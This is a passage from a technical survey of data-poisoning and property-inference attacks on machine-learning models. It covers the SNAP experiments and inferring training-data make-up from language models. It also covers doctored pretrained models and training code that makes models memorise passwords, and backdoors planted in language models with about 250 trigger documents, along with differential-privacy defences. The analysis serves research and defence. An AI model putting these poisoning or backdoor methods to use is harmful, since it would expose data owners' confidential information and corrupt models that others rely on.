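Chaudhari and colleagues tested 18 properties. Eleven came from two collections of US census records, Adult (48,842 records) and the larger Census data that Chase and colleagues had used. The other seven came from Bank Marketing, which records 45,211 contacts in a Portuguese bank's sales campaigns, and from the CelebA photographs. The attacker and the victim received separate halves of the training data. For the tables of records, the victim usually trained a small neural network with two hidden layers. Each accuracy figure is an average over 1,000 guesses, from only 100 trained models, each queried with ten sets of records.

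Without poisoning, the guesses on census records were close to chance. With 0.4% poisoning, 96% of guesses about whether the Adult data contained 1% or 3.5% saleswomen were correct. For all four census properties with fractions between 1% and 10%, 0.6% poisoning was enough for over 90% accuracy. For groups that made up more than 10% of the records, the attacker needed about 5% poisoning. Larger groups require more because, in the formula, the shift depends on the number of poisoned records relative to the size of the group.

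This suggests a shortcut for large groups: poisoning only a small subgroup. To distinguish 15% white men from 30%, the attacker needed 5% poisoning to reach 90% accuracy. When the attacker poisoned and queried only white men who had never married, 1% was enough. The shortcut works if the same share of white men has never married in both worlds, because doubling the number of white men then also doubles the number who have never married. The attacker has to choose a subgroup that meets this condition, which was true by design in the experiments. With this shortcut, the attack was close to 90% accurate on every large census group at 1.5% poisoning.

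The attack also worked well on properties that Chaudhari and colleagues hadn't picked by hand. They took every combination of the features behind their chosen Adult properties and found 15 groups that each made up more than 10% of the records. With 5% poisoning, the attack distinguished a proportion of 10% from one of 25% with over 93% accuracy for every group.

On photographs, the results depended heavily on the property:

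| Property in CelebA | Fractions compared | No poisoning | 5% poisoning | 10% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 30% and 70% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Older face | 25% and 60% | 57% | 99% | 99% |
| Wearing earrings | 15% and 40% | 40% | 73% | 79% |

The earrings test is the clearest exception to the rule that more poisoning makes the attack succeed reliably. Chaudhari and colleagues don't explain why. The network was being trained to tell men from women, and perhaps it didn't recognise earrings well enough to treat their wearers as a separate group.

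The drop in accuracy on overfitted six-layer networks, described earlier, appeared both for white men at 2% poisoning and for saleswomen at 0.2%. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that strengthen one another, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) list five works in which poisoning helps an attacker infer the make-up of training data. They attribute the effect partly to models memorising unusual records. This explanation fits poorly with the drop in accuracy, because the overfitted networks should have leaked more if memorisation were the main cause.

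The survey notes that one person can add the records and another can query the finished model. A data supplier could sell the opportunity to carry out the attack to someone who has only a customer's access to the model.

A victim might notice the poisoning from a drop in the model's performance. Poisoning lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 8% for large groups. The score barely changed at the lower shares of poisoned data needed for small groups and the subgroup shortcut.

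### When the attacker sees only labels

Chaudhari and colleagues also adapted SNAP to label-only access. The predicted label flips when the poisoned logit rises above zero, so the attacker needs a poisoning share that pushes most logits above zero in the first world and leaves most of them below zero in the second. For the saleswoman with a clean probability of 10%, Theorem 4.1 gives these values:

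| Poisoning share | Logit, 1% world | Logit, 3.5% world | Gap | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.20 | −2.20 | 0 | Original in both |
| 0.4% | −0.50 | −1.38 | 0.88 | Original in both |
| 1.2% | 0.48 | −0.62 | 1.09 | Flipped in the first only |
| 5% | 1.89 | 0.68 | 1.21 | Flipped in both |

Her label differs between the worlds only for shares between about 0.7% and 2.5%. In the experiment on saleswomen, Chaudhari and colleagues calculated a share of 1.23%, and at that share the attack using only labels was 98% accurate. Its accuracy rose and then fell as they added more records. Chase and colleagues had seen the same pattern.

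An attacker who sees confidence scores avoids this problem. As the poisoning share grows, the gap between the two logits approaches $\log(t_1/t_0)$ rather than zero, and for fractions of 1% and 3.5% that limit is 1.25. At 5% poisoning, the model gives the saleswoman the flipped label in both worlds, with 87% confidence in the first and 66% in the second. The attacker can therefore add more records than necessary without losing the signal, as long as the victim doesn't notice.

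Membership inference also raises the problem of how much to poison. *Chameleon* (2023) describes an attack that adapts its poisoning to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, again using only the model's predicted labels.

### Compared with the 2021 attack

The main comparison between SNAP and the earlier attack by Chase and colleagues used logistic regression on the Census data. With 3% poisoning, SNAP was 91% accurate at telling whether women made up 30% or 50% of the training data, and the earlier attack was 57% accurate. With 2% poisoning, SNAP was 93% accurate at telling whether Black people made up 10% or 25%, and the earlier attack was 58% accurate. SNAP took 13.6 seconds on a laptop-class processor, and the earlier attack took 768.2 seconds.

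The gap in accuracy looks larger than it would in a fair comparison, for two reasons. SNAP used confidence scores, while the earlier attack used only labels. The earlier attack was also the rebuilt version, whose accuracy at 3% poisoning was well below the original result, although its designers confirmed that the settings were similar to theirs.

A second comparison removes the first of these advantages by restricting SNAP to labels:

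| Property | Fractions compared | Poisoning share | SNAP, labels only | Chase and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% and 25% | 3.7% | 100% | 97% |
| Female | 30% and 50% | 4.5% | 98% | 70% |
| Private-sector worker | 20% and 40% | 1.1% | 94% | 56% |
| White man | 15% and 30% | 5.7% | 95% | 65% |

SNAP still does better in every case, but here it used the subgroup shortcut. For private-sector workers, it poisoned only those who worked in transportation. Chaudhari and colleagues also chose each poisoning share to suit SNAP. A share of 1.1% is tiny beside a group that makes up 20% or 40% of the data, so an attack that spreads its records over the whole group is unlikely to work. The earlier attack could probably use the same shortcut, but nobody appears to have tested this. The table therefore shows that concentrating the poison is effective, but not how much SNAP's simpler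 way of reading the answers contributes.

On the CelebA photographs, SNAP needed less poisoning than the earlier attack to tell whether 30% or 70% of the faces were male. It was 92% accurate with 2% poisoning, while the earlier attack needed 5%. SNAP also used two shadow models per fraction instead of 500. Without poisoning, however, the earlier attack was 73% accurate and SNAP only 47%. The earlier attack trains a classifier on hundreds of models, so it can detect faint differences in a few answers. SNAP measures a single shift in confidence across the whole group, which is large only with poisoning.

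As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published an attempt to repeat SNAP's main experiments. Duddu and colleagues ran new experiments for their survey, but on other combinations of attacks.

### Is the group there at all?

Setting $t_0$ to zero turns the attack into a test of whether a training set contains any records from a group. An attacker could use it to check, for example, whether a company has any customers born in Germany. Unlike membership inference, which checks for one record that the attacker already has, this test doesn't require any particular person's record.

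If the clean data has no records with the property, only the poisoned records have it, and an ideal model would give the flipped label with certainty. If the clean data has a few, their labels counteract the poisoned ones, and the model would be less certain. A handful of poisoned records is enough to make the difference visible, because clean records with the property are rare even when present.

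Chaudhari and colleagues tested three groups: people born in Germany (0% or 0.1% of the Adult data), people in protective services such as policing (0% or 0.05%), and people of Cuban origin (0% or 0.2% of the Census data). With eight poisoned records, the attack was more than 95% accurate on all three. Without poisoning, accuracy ranged from 29% to 62%. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that the threshold was based on accidental differences between the shadow models, which led to wrong guesses about the victim's model.

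In the example settings of *snap sp23*, the code that Chaudhari and colleagues released, the poisoning share for people born in Germany is 0.08% and the group's share is 0.1%. That is about four poisoned records for every five clean records from the group. The settings also show that 100 queries can be enough for the attacker.

These tests don't show that the attack can detect a single person. In a training set of 10,000 records, the three groups would have between 5 and 20 members. The attacker knew in advance how large the group would be if it was present, and trained shadow models for exactly that size. According to *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025), other researchers have shown that an attacker can test for a group's presence without poisoning, in an attack called "distributional membership inference".

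### Estimating an unknown proportion

So far the attacker has chosen between two known fractions. To estimate a fraction from scratch, they could train shadow models for every candidate value and see which ones match the victim's model best, but a hundred candidates would take at least a hundred models. The formula offers a quicker way, because the logits fall steadily as the group gets larger. The attacker can therefore use binary search, which halves the range of possible answers at each step:

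1. Query the victim's poisoned model and note the lowest and highest logits.
2. Train two shadow models with a guessed fraction, starting at 50%, and the same poisoned records.
3. Stop if at least 95% of the shadow models' logits fall within the victim's range.
4. Otherwise, try a larger fraction if the shadow logits are too high, or a smaller one if they are too low, and repeat.

Chaudhari and colleagues allowed at most six rounds, for a total of twelve shadow models. A run of all six rounds took under seven and a half minutes on the Census data. By their account, the earlier methods of Chase and colleagues and of Suri and Evans needed thousands of shadow models to reach a precision of only 10 percentage points.

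The estimates below are averages over five trials:

| Group | True share | No poisoning | 1% poisoning | 3% poisoning | 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | 3.0% | 32.6% | 3.1% | – | – |
| Saleswomen | 3.9% | 24.9% | 4.3% | – | – |
| Divorced men | 5.4% | 33.7% | 6.1% | – | – |
| People with a bachelor's degree | 10.0% | 58.3% | 10.4% | – | – |
| Black people | 10.2% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
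| Private-sector workers | 40.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| White men | 43.0% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Women | 52.1% | 30.3% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

Poisoning 1% of the data turns a useless estimate into a good one for the smaller groups. The larger groups are harder to estimate. The estimate for white men is off by 17 percentage points at 1% poisoning, and the estimate for private-sector workers stays at 50% until poisoning reaches 5%.

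That 50% is the search's starting guess. When there is little poisoning relative to the group, the logits for different fractions overlap so much that the first guess already passes the test in step 3. This may also have made the result for women look more accurate, because their true share of 52.1% is close to the starting guess. The averages of 40% and 45% at 5% poisoning are exactly what five trials would give if each had stopped at either 37.5% or 50%. The results for large groups are therefore less precise than the small errors in the last column suggest.

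The search is also coarser than its nominal precision of 0.1 percentage points. Six rounds of halving, starting from 50%, can only produce multiples of about 1.6%. The estimate of 3.1% for construction workers is one of these values, and no other available value is closer to the true proportion. An attacker could get a finer estimate by allowing more rounds, each requiring two more shadow models. However, the test could distinguish neighbouring fractions only if their logits differed enough.

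The attacker doesn't need to choose exactly the right poisoning share, as expected given the persistent gap between the logits. For divorced men, a share of 0.5% gave the best estimate, but the average at 5% was still within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. The stopping rule matters more. In the same test at 5%, stopping when only 70% of the logits fell within the victim's range raised the average estimate from 5.8% to 13.7%, because the search ended before it had moved far enough from its starting guess.

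## Can the make-up of a language model's training data be inferred?

If a language model was trained on a hospital's dialogues, an attacker can have it generate a few thousand more and count how many of the patients are women. With a classifier, the attacker has to work backwards from labels or confidence scores to the training data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested the counting method with a benchmark called PropInfer. When the models were trained in one common way, the estimated share was usually within a few percentage points of the true one, even though the attacker added no records to the training data.

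### Two ways of fine-tuning

Developers usually build a specialised model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing general model further on a smaller collection. PropInfer uses ChatDoctor, a public collection of exchanges in which a patient describes a problem and a doctor replies. Call the patient's text $x$ and the doctor's reply $y$. A language model $f$ assigns a probability to each next word or word fragment, and so to whole texts. Fine-tuning for chat completion lowers the loss on the entire exchange, which splits into two parts:

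$$-\log f(x,y)\;=\;-\log f(x)\;-\;\log f(y\mid x)$$

Fine-tuning for question answering uses only the last term, so the model is trained to predict how doctors reply to a given description, but not which patients write in.

An attacker can do without poisoning because of the term $-\log f(x)$, which is lowest, on average, when the model produces each kind of description as often as it occurs in the data. If 30% of the patients are women, a model that minimises this loss will write as a woman 30% of the time. A classifier learns only the probability of a label given a record, and in the game that Chase and colleagues defined, that probability does not depend on the share of women unless the attacker adds poisoned records. A model trained for question answering is similar to the classifier, since it learns only the probability of an output given an input.

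### Counting women

The counting attack needs only ordinary access to the model. Huang, Yadav and colleagues gave each model three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and collected 2,000 continuations of each. They had ChatGPT label the patient in every text as male, female or unclear. They then dropped the unclear texts and calculated the share of women among the rest. Earlier researchers had used the same approach on image models that generate faces.

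Their other attack also relies on generated text but requires much more knowledge. The attacker must know the general model the victim started from, the fine-tuning method and the size of the data set. The attacker also needs similar dialogues that differ from the victim's only in the share of women. The attacker uses these dialogues to fine-tune five or six shadow models at each of seven shares, from 20% to 80% women, and records how often certain words appear in the models' output. The attacker then uses this data to train a standard prediction method to estimate the share of women from word frequencies.

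The victims' models were built from three general models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each. For each general model, Huang, Yadav and colleagues made nine data sets of 6,500 dialogues: three with 30% women, three with 50% and three with 70%. The table gives the error in percentage points, averaged over those three shares.

| Fine-tuning | General model | Counting | Word frequencies | Asking the model outright |
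|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completion | Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Chat completion | Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | no answer |
| Chat completion | Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
| Question answering | Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Question answering | Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | no answer |
| Question answering | Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 13.0 |

Answering "50%" every time would give an average error of 13.3 points. Counting gives a far smaller error than that after chat completion, but a larger one after question answering. Asking the model for the percentage is about as accurate as always answering "50%" in both cases.

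With 6,000 texts and a true share of one half, chance alone would cause an error of about 0.6 percentage points. Most of the error after chat completion therefore comes from the model's imperfect imitation of its data, and collecting more text wouldn't remove it. An attacker can also use far fewer texts, since 1,000 kept the average error below 4 points for all three general models.

After fine-tuning on question answering, the general model's earlier tendencies seem to dominate its output. Before any medical fine-tuning, Llama-1 wrote as a woman in 64% of cases. When the true share of women in the fine-tuning data was 30%, the count-based estimate was off by 36.5 points. Since a share can't be negative, the estimate must have been about 67%, so fine-tuning had barely changed the mix of patients in the model's output.

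Word frequencies reveal some information that counting misses. After chat completion, the most informative words were mostly obvious ones, such as "his", "her" and "female". After question answering, they were more often indirect, such as "ovaries" for Llama-1 and "cigarette" for Llama-3, and their frequencies tracked the share of women less closely. The errors may make this attack look slightly better than it is, because the true shares of 30%, 50% and 70% were among the seven that the attacker's shadow models used. A share they did not use, such as 43%, would be a harder test.

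The attack can also depend on knowing which general model the target was built on. When Huang, Yadav and colleagues used shadow models trained from Llama-3 to attack a question-answering model built on Llama-1, the error was about 20 percentage points at true shares of both 30% and 70%, no better than always guessing 50%. The mismatch made little difference when the target was fine-tuned for chat completion.

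### Why childbirth was harder to infer

The benchmark's other three traits are whether the patient's main concern is a mental disorder, a digestive disorder or childbirth, which includes pregnancy and infertility. For these traits, the researchers fine-tuned on 50,000 dialogues and tried only the attacks that need no similar data. The ranges below cover the counting attack's errors on all three general models, in percentage points.

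| Concern | True share | Error before fine-tuning | Error after question answering | Error after chat completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorder | 5.1% | 1.8–3.5 | 1.4–2.6 | 0.6–1.9 |
| Digestive disorder | 12.7% | 4.2–9.6 | 1.8–3.9 | 1.4–1.8 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 9.9–10.3 | 7.6–8.0 | 4.6–7.0 |

After question answering, counting works better for diagnosis than it did for sex. Huang, Yadav and colleagues suspect this is because the doctor's reply also reveals the diagnosis, whereas the patient's sex appears mainly in the patient's own description.

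Childbirth is the exception, and the column of errors before fine-tuning suggests that this is because Llama-3 rarely wrote about it to begin with. Before fine-tuning, 8% of the model's texts were about digestive disorders and 1.7% about mental disorders, but only 0.3% were about childbirth. Fine-tuning had to raise the childbirth share to 10.6%, but raised it only part of the way. If the remaining error is an underestimate, as seems likely, the attacker would have estimated the share at about 3% after question answering and 6% after chat completion.

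It is less clear why the general models rarely write about childbirth. Huang, Yadav and colleagues suspect that safety training made Llama-3 less likely to write about sensitive topics such as pregnancy and abortion. But Llama-1 and Pythia wrote about childbirth almost as rarely, and their developers released both without that kind of safety training. Perhaps an opening like "I have a medical question" tends to lead to other complaints.

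The results for diagnoses are weaker evidence than those for sex, because each diagnosis had only one true share and an estimate could be right by luck. Only the experiments on sex show that the estimate changes when the data changes. When asked directly, the Llama-1 models came within 0.2 percentage points of the share of digestive disorders, closer than counting did. But the error was the same in every repetition, so the models were probably repeating a stock answer of 12.5%. Pythia's output was within 1.8 points of the share of mental disorders before it had seen any dialogues, and fine-tuning brought it no closer.

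### Would poisoning help?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether poisoned records make property inference on a language model more accurate.

The results above suggest that poisoning would add little after chat-completion training, because counting already gives a close estimate. Poisoning could help more after question-answering training, but the theorem of Chase and colleagues doesn't show whether it would. The theorem covers accurate classifiers with two labels, whereas a language model can give a vast number of replies and starts with strong tendencies of its own.

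### Matching a model's output to candidate mixtures

An attacker can also compare a model's output with several collections of known make-up and see which fits best. This possibility emerged from work with a protective purpose. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, wanted to help data owners find out whether someone had fine-tuned a model on their records without permission. Their audit collects text from the suspect model and scores its similarity to the owner's data:

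$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity in meaning}}{e^{k\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the two collections differ in their use of characteristic words, and $k$ sets the weight of that difference. A high score requires similar content and vocabulary. Two samples of court judgments from Delaware scored 0.85 against each other, while judgments from Delaware and Arizona scored 0.58.

To test the audit as an attack, Huang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of judgments from the two states. They then compared each model's output with five reference collections:

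| Delaware's share of the training data | Reference 0% Delaware | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.647 | **0.823** | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.659 |
| 50% | 0.632 | 0.830 | **0.839** | 0.769 | 0.747 |
| 75% | 0.671 | 0.781 | 0.815 | **0.833** | 0.828 |

The correct mixture scored highest all three times, which blind guessing among five options would achieve once in 125 attempts. But two of the wins were by only 0.009 and 0.005. Huang, Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and the 95% intervals they report for other scores are between 0.06 and 0.09 wide. Repeating the test with fresh samples might well change the order. However, scores computed from the same model output share some of their random error, so the gaps between them may be more reliable than the scores.

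The model trained on 25% Delaware judgments matched the pure Delaware collection slightly better than the pure Arizona one, although three quarters of its data came from Arizona. The test apparently distinguishes mixed from unmixed data more reliably than it measures the proportions in a mixture.

It was also a favourable case for the attacker, because the words that best characterised the two collections included "Delaware" and "Arizona", and few sensitive traits are marked by such obvious words. The attacker also needs sample judgments from both states and must know that the data came from those two sources. According to Huang, Wu and colleagues, the evidence weakens or disappears when the data of interest is a small part of a large mixture.

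Their method of collecting text may matter more for property inference than their scores do. It starts with empty or neutral prompts, then uses altered versions of the model's own output as new prompts. They compared this with handwritten openings, like the "Hi, doctor" ones PropInfer uses, on models fine-tuned on ChatDoctor dialogues. Ideally, the generated text would score the same as the real training data when each is compared with a reference collection. The scores differed by an average of 0.19 with handwritten openings and 0.05 with the new method. PropInfer's counts might therefore improve with better prompts, though nobody appears to have tried this.

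The audit also worked on a commercial model. After fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano on 3,000 medical texts, Huang, Wu and colleagues recorded scores above 0.76 for the true source and about 0.42 for a decoy. Differential privacy didn't hide the source of the data in their other models, as expected, since it protects single records.

### An attacker who supplies the starting model

Most developers who fine-tune a model start from one that someone else trained. In *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023), Tian, Suya and colleagues study an attacker who publishes a doctored image model and waits for a victim to build on it. The attacker never touches the victim's data but wants to know whether it contains any pictures of a particular person or group.

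The attack relies on the victim reusing the early layers of the model unchanged and training only the later ones. The early layers convert each image into a list of numbers, called activations. During training, the change to a weight in the next layer is proportional to the activation it multiplies:

$$\text{change in weight}\;\propto\;\text{error signal}\times\text{activation}$$

The attacker trains the early layers so that certain activations are zero unless the image shows the chosen person or group. The weights attached to those activations then change only if the victim's training data includes such images, and even a few are enough. The attacker can look for these changes in the finished model.

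Tian and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attacker rates a model trained with such images as more likely to have used them than a model trained without them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. Each victim model had 10,000 training images.

| Victim's task | Attacker looks for | Ordinary model, 10 images | Doctored model, 10 images | Ordinary model, 100 images | Doctored model, 100 images |
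|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising gender | A specific person | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Detecting smiles | Older people | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Predicting age | Asian people | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

The poisoned models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on their ordinary tasks, so their accuracy would not make a victim suspicious. The results for ten images generally require access to the victim's weights. An attacker who saw only confidence scores needed about 50 images among the 10,000 to reach an AUC above 0.9.

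A suspicious victim would easily catch this simple version by noticing an unusual number of zeros among the activations. Tian and colleagues therefore built a less conspicuous version, and standard anomaly detectors flagged fewer than 10% of the relevant images in nearly every setting. The change also weakened the attack. For older people in the smile-detection data, the AUC was only about 0.8, even with more than 100 images.

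These experiments test whether a group is present, not how large it is. They also depend on the early layers staying fixed, which is common for image classifiers but less so for language models. Huang, Yadav and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned theirs with LoRA, a popular method that adds small trainable components, usually in many layers. Such training could change the activations the attacker arranged, so the results may not apply to language models.

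### An attacker who supplies the training code

Attackers can also tamper with code that victims get from other people, and research on this threat has mainly recovered individual records. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes altered training code that hides training samples in a model's weights, where they survive the compression that developers often apply before release. In a small user study, most participants failed to detect or question the malicious code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar attack on language models that victims fine-tune on their own machines. The altered code finds secrets such as passwords during training and makes the model memorise them.

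An attacker who can alter the training code should find it easier to extract a proportion than a record. The code can count the women in the training data, for example, and store their percentage to the nearest whole number in seven bits. This attack doesn't need a statistical link between the trait and the model's behaviour, so the theorems about poisoned records don't apply. *Code-Poisoning Property Inference Attacks* (2026) applies altered training code directly to property inference.

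### Combining attacks on a finished model

Attackers can also strengthen property inference after training. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines it with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model err. The amount of change needed can depend on the make-up of the training data, which gives the attacker an extra clue. On an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, the combination raised property inference accuracy from 89% to 96%.

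Liu and colleagues deliberately left out attacks on training, so their results don't measure the effect of poisoning. They do show that an attacker with access only to a finished image classifier can sometimes do well without poisoning, given shadow models and similar data. Duddu and colleagues also found support for their prediction that property inference benefits from other attacks on a finished model, such as copying it through repeated queries or reconstructing some of its training records.

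## How serious is the threat, and what protects a data owner?

An outsider would find it harder to steer a model to a chosen target than to infer a property of its training data. To steer it, the attacker needs all the clean data, the loss and the regularisation strength. An employee might have these, and so might an outsider if the victim trains on a public data set and adds only a few new contributions. Someone who can only email a company that retrains its spam filter sees none of the clean mail, and Chase and colleagues note that attackers who can't see the clean data are provably weaker.

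The attacker must also supply a large enough share of the training set. In the main steering experiments on linear models, the poisoning share ranged from just under 2% to about 32%. Few outsiders could supply that much of a large collection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be only about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical collection for training language models.

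The requirements for property inference are more plausible, particularly when organisations pool their data. One of ten equal contributors supplies 10% of the training set, which was enough in most of the experiments on classifiers. Contributors usually know the training method too. According to Chase and colleagues, most practical ways of training on pooled data without revealing it require every party to know the algorithm and the features. An outside attacker might still add records to the pool by infecting the devices that collect the data.

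Similar data can be harder to get. A bank, for example, can't easily collect records like those of a rival's customers. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker at one bank who trains shadow models on its customers and uses them to attack another bank's model. The attack becomes less accurate if the two groups of customers differ in other ways. Many experiments avoid this problem by splitting one data set between attacker and victim, so their success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve.

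### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning a tiny share of its training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

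The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

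The 250 records that can plant a backdoor aren't enough to steer a model to every chosen target. Clean text almost never contains the backdoor's trigger, so it rarely conflicts with the backdoor. But if the target model gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs, it conflicts with the clean data, and more so with every clean record. In the single-number example, moving the mean of 100 zeros to 0.5 took 100 added 1s. With a million zeros, it would take a million 1s, and adding 250 would move the mean only to about 0.00025.

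The lower bound in Theorem 2 reflects the same difference. Its numerator contains the target's extra loss on all the clean records. A target that differs from the clean model only when a trigger is present has no extra loss on clean data, so only the penalty on its larger weights remains.

Property inference also depends on the relative number of poisoned records, because the attacker has to shift the balance of labels within a group. If 40 poisoned records are enough in a training set of 10,000, an attacker needs about 4,000 in a million, provided the group grows in proportion. If the group stays the same size, an attacker testing whether a few customers of a particular kind are present might need no more poisoned records in a million than in 10,000, although the model might learn too little about such a small group for the test to work.

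The backdoor result involved a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and more complex behaviours may take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In another experiment, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

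### Who is harmed when a proportion leaks?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that property inference poses little risk to privacy. Researchers in database privacy usually consider a disclosure harmful if it links a record to a person or reveals a confidential fact about a person. Revealing a proportion does neither, because an outsider who learns that 12% of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a mental disorder can infer only that any one patient has about a 12% chance of having one. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that a leak might embarrass the model's owner, but doesn't regard that as a privacy harm to the people in the data.

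His wider concern is regulation. He thinks European rules treat releasing a trained model as comparable to releasing the data, which pushes developers towards protections that make their models less accurate.

Researchers who take the threat more seriously mostly consider a different victim. Chase and colleagues describe a financial company that would share a fraud detector but not its volume of each type of transaction. Yang and colleagues consider a bank whose model reveals that many of its borrowers default. Customers might lose confidence and withdraw their money, and in the worst case the bank could fail. Yang and colleagues suggest that data-protection rules may need to cover information that outsiders can infer from shared models, which is nearly the opposite of what Domingo-Ferrer wants.

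These positions are compatible as descriptions of the risk. A leaked default rate can harm a bank even if nobody learns which customers defaulted. But the examples of business harm are hypothetical, and a competitor may have easier ways to estimate a default rate, such as reading the bank's accounts.

Some proportions reveal facts about individuals. Domingo-Ferrer gives the example of a phone in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. If all the data on the phone are its owner's health measurements, a property of that data set is a property of the owner. The same can happen in a larger group when the proportion is close to 0% or 100%. If an attacker knows that someone's record is in the training set and infers that everyone in it has a certain disease, the attacker has learned that person's diagnosis.

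A leak can also harm people without identifying them. In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) imagines an insurer that queries a hospital's model and works out whether its training data came mainly from intensive care or from the emergency department. The insurer might then use this information to set discriminatory prices. That would harm patients as a group, a kind of harm the two traditional categories don't cover.

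### What differential privacy hides

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. It requires a random training method $M$. Take any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible models. The method is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. Developers can provide this guarantee by adding noise to the finished weights, to the training objective, or to each training step.

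The guarantee weakens quickly as more records differ, because the factor for $m$ differing records is $e^{m\epsilon}$. Suppose one training set of 1,000 people contains 300 women and another contains 700. At least 400 records differ, so even with $\epsilon=0.1$ the factor is $e^{40}$, more than $10^{17}$. The guarantee therefore allows the two sets to produce completely different models, and an attacker may be able to tell the sets apart.

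Differential privacy can, however, hide whether a very small group is in the training data, if $\epsilon$ is small enough. Adding a group of ten people changes the training set by ten records, so with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$ the factor is $e^{10\times0.1}=e\approx2.7$. If the group is equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, no attacker can guess correctly more than $e/(1+e)\approx73\%$ of the time. This holds even if the attacker poisons the data, because the poisoned records are the same in both cases. The presence tests described earlier were over 95% accurate for groups of 5 to 20 people. These settings would have limited their accuracy to between 62% and 88%, depending on the group's size. With $\epsilon=1$, the limit for ten people is above 99.99%, which is no real protection.

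Naidu tested differential privacy against a simple attack, without poisoning, on an income model trained only on men. The attacker compares the model's accuracy on men and women and takes a large gap as a sign that the training data contained only one sex. The gap was 14.3 percentage points without differential privacy and still 13.2 with it at $\epsilon=1$. Differential privacy limited the influence of each man's record, but the model still had no data on women.

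Differential privacy also lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on the setting. In Naidu's test, the model's accuracy on men fell only from 79.7% to 78.6%. Domingo-Ferrer says that meaningful privacy settings can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Naidu's data came from a survey of nearly 200,000 people, and noise usually does less damage when there are more records to average over.

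### How many poisoned records differential privacy can absorb

The same limit on individual records restricts an attacker who wants to steer the model. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, define a cost that measures how far the attacker is from success. For a target model $\theta^*$, the cost is half the squared distance $\|\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$. Since the noise makes the trained model random, the attacker tries to lower the expected cost $J$. If the learner is differentially private with $\delta=0$, and the attacker adds, removes or alters at most $k$ records in the clean data $D$ to produce $\tilde D$, then

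$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\;e^{-k\epsilon}\,J(D)$$

To see why, pick any level of cost. Changing one record can reduce the probability of exceeding that level by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. This is true for every level, so it is also true for the average cost, and $k$ changes can reduce the average by a factor of at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. An attacker who wants to divide the cost by $\tau$ therefore has to change at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\tau$ records, rounded up:

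| Reduction in expected cost | $\epsilon=0.01$ | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 70 records | 7 | 1 |
| By 90% | 231 | 24 | 3 |
| By 99% | 461 | 47 | 5 |

The bound covers every attack, including one that uses extreme records. With neither such a guarantee nor limits on values, one extreme record was enough to move a mean to any target.

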